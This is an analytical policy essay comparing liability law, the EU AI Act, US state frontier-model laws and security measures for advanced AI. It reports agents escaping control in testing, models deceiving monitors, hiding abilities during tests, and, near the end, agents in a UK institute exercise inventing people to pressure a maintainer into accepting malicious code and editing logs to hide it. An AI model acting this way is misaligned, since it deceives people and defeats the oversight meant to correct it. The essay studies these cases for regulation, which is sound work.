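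*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

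If the figures are right, a consumer-protection investigation uncovered dozens of control failures that the public didn't know about. But Bonta's office opened the investigation only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the complaint relies on the company's own publications. Deception claims may also lead a cautious company to say less about safety, because every statement it makes is one more that a lawyer can compare with its internal records.

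The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians instead. A $400,000 penalty would have little effect on OpenAI, and an order to change how it tests its models would probably do more for safety.

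### Leicht's case against the product frame

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that governments should mostly stop regulating advanced AI through its outputs and outcomes. He argued that they should focus instead on what goes into it, including data, computing power and the companies that build the models. This approach is related to entity-based regulation. He accepted that it means tolerating some scams and other preventable harms.

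He first argued that the general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal, and that developers can't easily remove one without the other. Yet liability doesn't offset harm against benefits, so a company that has helped a million pupils still pays for the one person it injured. Groups worried about scams, jobs or disease each push for a rule against their own danger, and nobody defends the benefits those rules would remove.

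This is only partly right about American law, because the risk-utility test for design defects does weigh a product's usefulness against its dangers. The test works well where a safer version is available. For example, a court can ask whether ChatGPT would be a worse tutor if it flattered people less. The test gives a court much less guidance when the danger comes from knowledge of biology that the tutor needs, and it never adds up the effects on society as a whole.

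Leicht also thinks autonomy makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. With an ordinary tool, the user is to blame for misuse and the maker for failures in advertised use. An agent that works for many people, follows vague instructions or goes rogue may fit neither case. He draws on Dean Ball's objection to strict liability, which is that developers who can't predict an agent's actions can't make it safe by being careful, and may decide not to release it.

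However, the Hugging Face case had an obvious defendant, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The law has long held people responsible for things that act on their own, such as dogs. Leicht's worry seems stronger for an agent that one company trained, another modified and fifty customers share.

His other objections concern what product rules overlook. If smartphones did harm teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app caused it, so a review of each release would have found nothing alarming. AI companions could have a similar cumulative effect. Courts can address part of this afterwards, and Bernard and Hendrix described a landmark settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. But the settlement came many years after those teenagers started using it, and a suit against one company shows little about the combined effect of all the companies.

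A company racing its competitors may also release an unsafe model and risk the lawsuits. Liability deters it only if it expects to be around to pay, which is uncertain, as the position of Character.AI's creditors shows. After a catastrophe, the damages could exceed the assets of any AI company. Leicht's last objection is that product rules don't cover a model used only inside the company that built it. This is true of ordinary product liability, but California in its suit, and Iowa in a separate count over the testing of agents, are trying to reach such models by other legal routes.

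The best reply to Leicht is that liability doesn't depend on anyone predicting the harm, whereas his own approach requires officials to know which inputs matter. Garcia could sue without any legislature first listing sycophancy as a risk, and she did so about a year before California's governor signed the companion law. Courts can also act quickly. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman who said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her obtained a court order within days. The order kept his account blocked and required OpenAI to hand over his chat logs.

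This reply is convincing for survivable harms with a victim who can sue, but weak for a first catastrophe, because a system that improves in response to injuries can't do so until some have happened. Leicht would answer that campaigners have limited political capital and shouldn't use it here. But the families' lawsuits needed no new law, so advocates of frontier regulation have used very little political capital on them.

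### The six test risks in American courts

American courts deal best with injuries to users, who can claim compensation and sometimes force changes to a product. Courts deal less reliably with harmful or false output, where the free-speech defence is strongest, although a company's promises of accuracy can support a deception claim.

Victims of a weapon or cyberattack could sue the AI developer, but they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty despite the attacker's crime. The Florida State litigation may indicate how hard that is. Model theft would matter to a consumer-protection lawyer mainly if the company had misled people about its security.

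California's complaint directly describes a model deceiving its developer, even though that isn't a product injury. Under European product law, no one would have an obvious reason to describe it. California's nuisance claim could also cover loss of control of an unreleased model, but no court has yet accepted the nuisance theory for AI, and Bonta used it only after agents had attacked another company.

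## Laws that regulate models by what they can do

A few recent laws apply earlier than content or product rules, once a developer has trained a powerful enough model, even if nobody has decided what to sell it for. The EU's AI Act has a chapter of this kind, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Lawmakers wrote these rules with catastrophic risk in mind. To identify dangerous models in advance, they mostly chose to measure the amount of computation used in training.

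### The EU's chapter on models

The AI Act's first draft omitted general-purpose models. This became hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people began using one program for homework, contracts and medical questions. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct that would burden European start-ups less. That December, negotiators agreed to put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful.

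The chapter relies on a distinction between a model and a system. A model is what training produces, and a system adds whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window or access to a calendar. The chatbot app from the first section is a system, and its model could also run a bank's helpline and a hospital's note-taking software. A different company might be responsible for each system, but only the developer decided what went into the model. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety training determines whether a model can make them, though the images may appear wherever people use the model.

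Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", the developer must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

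The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure that, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its test results or the number of businesses that use it. This lets the EU apply its systemic-risk rules to a dangerous model trained with less compute, provided that officials find out about it.

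### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

Signatories must analyse four risks for every model in the top tier: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; major cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people on a large scale; and loss of control.

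In assessing the weapons risk, the chatbot company might decide that the risk becomes unacceptable if the model gives a novice enough help to produce a known pathogen. It would then test whether the model can give that much help, leave a margin for abilities the tests may have missed, add safeguards if necessary, and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it thinks the release is safe. The company sets the limit itself, but the AI Office can dispute it.

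Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, test these models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

As in product law, the chapter's duties fall on a "provider" that places a model on the EU market. The Code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development. But under a recital to the Act, the duties shouldn't apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. So the EU can ask a lot about how a released model behaved before release, but much less about a model the developer only uses internally.

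### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have held developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from his office, presented the new bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Newsom signed it that September, although it used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill he had vetoed.

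Transparency is a less demanding aim than prevention. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explained that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and being too late if they wait, so SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to produce evidence that officials can check. That evidence is meant to inform stricter laws later. In November 2026 the governor's office was already announcing next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

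SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

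SB 53 differs most clearly from product law in its duty to report on internal use, which applies even when a model has no customers and has not been released. The duty's weakness is that the company chooses how to assess the risk. A company that promised little in its framework could easily comply with it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

California also defines "catastrophic" precisely. The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

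New York and Illinois followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the financial trade publication The Paypers, reported that New York had opened registration for large developers and would fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. The main addition in Illinois is a requirement for an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) called the first in any state.

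| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside checks | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model chapter | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | The AI Office can test models; the Code expects outside evaluators in many cases | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | None required, but companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
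| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | State registration, no audit | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | In force from January 2027 |

The laws also set different deadlines for reporting incidents (15 days in California and 72 hours in New York), but how they define an incident matters more.

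### Where the compute line falls

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Researchers estimate how many operations a model's main training run needs by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model is trained on, and then by six. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, they count only the active ones. Three hypothetical models illustrate the two thresholds.

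| Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at about 40 percent of their top speed, would reach the EU's compute threshold in 29 days and California's in 289 days.

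When California chose the higher threshold, 10^26 operations, it probably seemed safe to assume that the best models would exceed it. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders trying to work out which models the law covered would therefore often have been wrong.

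California's SB 53 might still apply because it counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the main run. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that Kaplan's figure already includes later training. Another commenter in the discussion noted that, given Kaplan's wording, the largest Claude models could have used more. That matters because some of California's duties apply to the developer and others to each model.

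Roughly the following duties would apply to a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations by a large company that has another model above 10^26.

| Duty | Does it apply to the smaller model? |
|---|---|
| California: publish and follow a safety framework | The company still needs one, but it doesn't have to cover this model |
| California: publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| California: send summaries of risk from internal use | No |
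| California: report critical safety incidents | Not if only this model is involved |
| California: protect whistleblowers | The company's staff keep their protection, which centres on catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| EU: test the model, reduce systemic risk, report incidents, secure the weights | Yes, if the company offers it in the EU |
| EU: documentation and copyright | Yes, if the company offers it in the EU |

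If the company had no larger model, it would have no duties under California's law. The same is true in New York, which uses the same threshold. Anthropic might well publish frameworks and risk reports anyway, as it did before any law required them, but it could also delay them, include less detail or stop publishing them.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than California's 10^26, so it can cover more models. Kaplan says many models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but these could still be well above 10^25. Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, however. Suppose a given ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and researchers cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. By 2027 it would take about 7 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, and by 2029 about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's too. The ability would be as dangerous as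 before, and more companies could afford it.

Compute still has advantages as a trigger for regulation. Developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, so a duty can begin before the model exists. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a test score, and a compute threshold exempts nearly all small companies. The American revenue threshold is more stable, but it doesn't measure danger and leaves out a well-funded start-up with no sales.

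Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main training run and before any training by reward. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect better algorithms, at least those that improve the main run. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It also doesn't reflect the later training by reward, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on loss could fail to cover a model that became dangerous at that stage.

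California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can't change the number, so the legislature would have to act on its advice.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The laws use compute to determine which models they cover, and they are best at drawing out information about what those models can do. The EU defines systemic risk by capabilities, and the frameworks California requires must state thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. Company practice developed in the same way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) noted that Anthropic's safety policy had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes misuse by people.

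The EU and California both address misalignment. The EU's Code lists a model's propensities among the sources of risk, including tendencies to deceive, seek power or resist having its goals changed. The frameworks California requires must address models that circumvent oversight. But companies will find it hard to turn these provisions into thresholds. Experts can check whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, even if the test is expensive. It is harder to check whether a model would sabotage a company's security research if it had the chance, because the answer depends on what counts as a chance and the model may recognise the test.

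Even a test that finds no sabotage can leave room for a lot of it. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 realistic opportunities to sabotage its work and it takes none of them. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the agent then does 10 million similar tasks a month, there could still be up to 3,000 acts of sabotage a month. Most might be trivial, but the test can't show that. And if the model can tell tests from real work, the calculation no longer applies, because the test didn't sample how the model behaves in real work.

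Regulators still have a decent reason to start with capabilities. A model that can't break into a power grid won't do so, whatever its inclinations, so a regulator who knows the model's limits can postpone the harder question of what those inclinations are. This argument stops holding as models become more capable, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that developers were relying on it heavily.

### Who writes the evidence on propensity

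The fullest public account is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the released model Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It separates claims about capability from claims about misalignment. One central claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each kind of evidence, taken alone, supports a rating of "unlikely" at most.

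Several weak arguments can combine into a strong one if they can fail separately. A model that is good at hiding its aims could undermine at least two of these arguments at once, since it would pass the behavioural tests and its predecessors might have passed theirs the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their propensities might change suddenly as they grow. It also asked Claude to review the assessment, and although Claude might catch errors, it is poorly suited to judge whether Claude can be trusted.

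Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good behaviour persuaded them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

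The reviewers judged what the models tend to do mostly by what they could do. Those capabilities are a good reason to think the models of July 2026 were safe, but they offer little reassurance about later models.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied on the published report would have formed too favourable a view of it.

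Ordinary use can also provide evidence of a model's propensities, as an earlier METR review shows. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that catastrophe was very unlikely. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR had also found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment missed. Regulators most need another source of evidence when a model has never been released outside the company, but such a model has no record of public use.

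Evaluators given deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence they relied on. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even a capability threshold can be disputed when the company that sets it also judges whether it has been crossed.

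Anthropic gets most of the attention here partly because it publishes the most material that others can criticise. Other developers have taken part in similar work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. But participation was voluntary, and no American law in force in 2026 would have required a company to take part.

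The Illinois audits will change that from 2028, if auditors have reliable evidence to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that they would, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework even if the tests were poor.

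She is probably right about the methods, but that seems a reason to widen access to the evidence rather than to delay audits. The METR reviewers had no agreed standard, but they found problems with Anthropic's argument by reading the internal version and knowing what to look for. Few people can do this, and they change employers. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined the state office that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

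### The six test risks under capability laws

These laws cover the risk that a model will help someone with a mass-casualty weapon or major cyberattack better than the other regimes so far. The danger is a capability that experts can test for, and both the EU and California name it in their laws.

The security duties in the EU and California also address model theft directly. In both places, a model below the relevant threshold can fall outside these duties, although in the EU the Commission could still designate it.

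The EU's Code and California's frameworks cover models that deceive their developers, which is an advance on the content and product rules. But most of the evidence on whether a model does this comes from its developer, and the developer's outside reviewers didn't trust that evidence enough to rule deception out.

On paper, California's SB 53 deals with loss of control of an unreleased model better than EU law does, because it addresses internal use, while the EU's duties depend heavily on the European market. But it may fall short in practice. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 hadn't covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

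The American laws are about catastrophes, so they almost entirely exclude injury to a single user. They also exclude ordinary false output. The EU's Code covers large-scale manipulation, but not a false claim about one person.

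## AI as a strategic asset: security agencies and the race with rivals

California and the EU treat a model that can break into a power grid as a danger wherever it is. A security agency in Washington or Beijing may see the same model as an advantage if its own country has it and a danger if the other does. Once officials think of capability as national power, they worry mainly that a rival will have it, or that their own side will get it too late.

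Suppose the company behind the chatbot from the first section finds that its next model hides some of its abilities during testing, and that fixing this would take three months. An official concerned with public safety would probably accept the delay and want other labs to hear about the problem. An official concerned with rivalry would see the three months as a loss and might prefer that nobody abroad learned of the flaw. The second official's concern is reasonable, because a rival that took the lead could be even more careless.

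### From chips to models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined both concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and test results. A model could fall under the order for abilities such as helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule requiring regular reports.

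Export controls are older and govern who gets the technology. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2023) explained. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to model weights and sorted countries into three tiers by the risk of diversion and misuse, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

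Officials have since loosened some chip controls and tightened others. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, used to presume that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The bureau's *News and Updates* lists the main conditions: the sale must not reduce supply to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. None of these conditions concerns how safely the buyer would train its models. But in November the bureau restricted remote use of the most advanced chips through data centres in third countries.

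The administration said selling the H200 to approved Chinese customers would strengthen national security, the same reason earlier officials gave for blocking such sales. Governments that think of AI as national power can therefore choose opposite policies.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models themselves. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented, partly because the department had long advised that using software remotely wasn't an export. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

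The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique Anthropic had seen exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

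Whichever side was right about the severity, a bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The department's order covered only foreigners because it relied on a power over exports. Its terms would have let a hacker in Ohio keep using Fable while barring a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic.

One of the legal grounds was the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks later, after evaluating "diversion risks", the department exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. By 1 July it had lifted the controls on both models.

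This was far more drastic than anything the state safety laws had produced. A commercial model with hundreds of millions of users became unavailable within hours of a government letter, and the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warned that private, one-off directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

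### The order on covered frontier models

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had backed away from an earlier version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, and that the final text cut this to 30.

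The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

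Developers can't refuse the label, even if they refuse to hand over a model. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a company can't see or contest the benchmark behind it. The NSA's authority also puts a different agency in charge. The Commerce Department's standards institute was home to the government's AI safety work. The department is consulted on the scheme, but the order doesn't list it among the agencies that advise on the label.

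The table compares the order with Biden's, using the six test risks.

| Test risk | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or false output | Guidance on labelling synthetic content | Not mentioned |
| Injury to a user | Agencies to protect consumers and patients | Not mentioned |
| Help with a weapon or major cyberattack | Both named | Only cyberattacks named |
| Theft of a model | Developers to report how they protect weights | Theft of American intellectual property by adversaries, with no new duty on developers |
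| A model deceiving its developer | Ability to evade human control by deception | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control of an unreleased model | Reports to government during development | Not mentioned, though developers can volunteer models still in development |

One passage on AI agents mainly covers deliberate misuse and may not cover misalignment. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including by using agents to obtain data unlawfully. The criminal laws it cites mostly require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, so if an agent broke into a hospital's network without anyone intending it, prosecutors might have no one to charge.

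A cyber benchmark has the same limitation. Suppose it has 100 break-in tasks, and a model that completes 70 gets the label. Two models each complete 80, but one attacks only its assigned targets, while the other also attacks a bystander's computer in one run out of 20. Both would get the same score and label unless someone read the records and thought the bystander mattered.

The White House finished its framework for these tests by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders didn't know which models it covered and called the arrangement de facto licensing. OpenAI's June release of GPT-5.6 supports that description, because the model went first to a short list of partners the government had approved,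 according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

### Copied models and mirrored fears

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company can do this without access to the original's weights. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) listed six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that the agencies said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the US of seeking a monopoly, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

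The title of the advisory that the NSA announced on its website describes campaigns "Against U.S. AI Companies", which makes the companies the victims and their lost lead the harm. Someone concerned with public safety would ask whether a copied model still refuses to help build a weapon. An earlier White House memo, from April, did raise the loss of safeguards. Although the memo was about espionage, it singled out safeguards on content, those that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

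American analysts also worry about Chinese models that were not copied from others. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that anyone can download. The concern is reasonable, but it applies just as much to models that American companies publish.

Five days after the advisory, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning that closely mirrors the American ones. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), he described AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability that endangered Chinese infrastructure, but didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. Although Chen heads a security agency,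 the first of his six risks, political rumours and harmful information, concerns content. The others include espionage, American technology controls and the effects of AI on warfare.

Some in Chinese industry want China to have a model equivalent to Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone. American officials would presumably treat a Chinese equivalent as a reason to move faster.

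### New names for two institutes

Britain and the US both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. The British government had promised that its institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. When it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The main risks it cited, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all involved people misusing AI. Yet the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

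The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias | Standards for authenticating AI-made content; the broad aim of addressing known harms |
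| Kept | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control, in its research though not in the announcement's examples | Testing models and writing voluntary standards |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the interior ministry | Comparing American and rival AI; looking for hidden behaviour in rivals' models; resisting foreign regulation of American companies |

The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It mainly gave up work on content and fairness. Its May 2025 research agenda still covered AI systems that escape human control, and that summer it launched a fund for alignment research.

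The American remit changed more. The Center must look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Researchers could use many of the same methods to check American models for hidden aims, but the stated task is to examine foreign ones. The remit emphasises "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and doesn't include loss of control among its examples.

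### Does race language weaken safety rules?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay by Abiri, who also argued for treating chatbots as media, disputes the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety rules to win a race. He argued that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up lasting protections, and cited a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also thinks that clear rules often help innovation, and that deregulation makes everyone less safe because propaganda tools, help with biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable systems will spread. Each country's fear of the other then gives both a reason to drop their rules.

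Leaders on both sides talk this way. In September 2026, The Straits Times published reports that Trump had dismissed warnings of AI doom to protect America's lead, and that a Chinese state newspaper had called Anthropic's appeal to slow down a Cold War tactic. Trump's June order also begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

It is harder to show that the language caused weaker rules. A government that dislikes regulation may use the race to justify what it already wanted to do, and Abiri himself said that deregulation serves technology companies and politicians. The licence requirement on Anthropic also shows that fear of a rival can lead to very strict controls, though these limited who had access and were much less clear about what would make a model safe.

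A country with a short lead can still have time for safety testing. If a lab is six months ahead and needs two months for tests, it can run them and stay in front. But neither side knows exactly how far ahead it is, so each may behave as though it had no time to spare. Abiri's case is strongest under that uncertainty, and weaker if one side has a large lead and would use it for safety work.

Engineers of nuclear and defence systems work to established limits on acceptable risk. In their 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced these limits with vaguer standards, and use talk of an arms race and of human extinction to hurry AI into military use. For comparison, civil aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion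 flight hours, and nobody can demonstrate anything close to that for a language model.

This is a good argument against putting such models in weapons systems on the basis of a few benchmark scores. The claim that loss of control is largely speculative is less convincing, because testers have since seen agents deceive real people without being told to.

### What the UK institute found

The best reply to both criticisms is that security bodies have the access and skill to find such behaviour. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network across 122 runs, ten of which produced the nineteen unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier.

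In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. The institute found no real-world harm as a result.

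Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). These figures are poor estimates of what either model tends to do, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent if later agents could build on what earlier ones had left.

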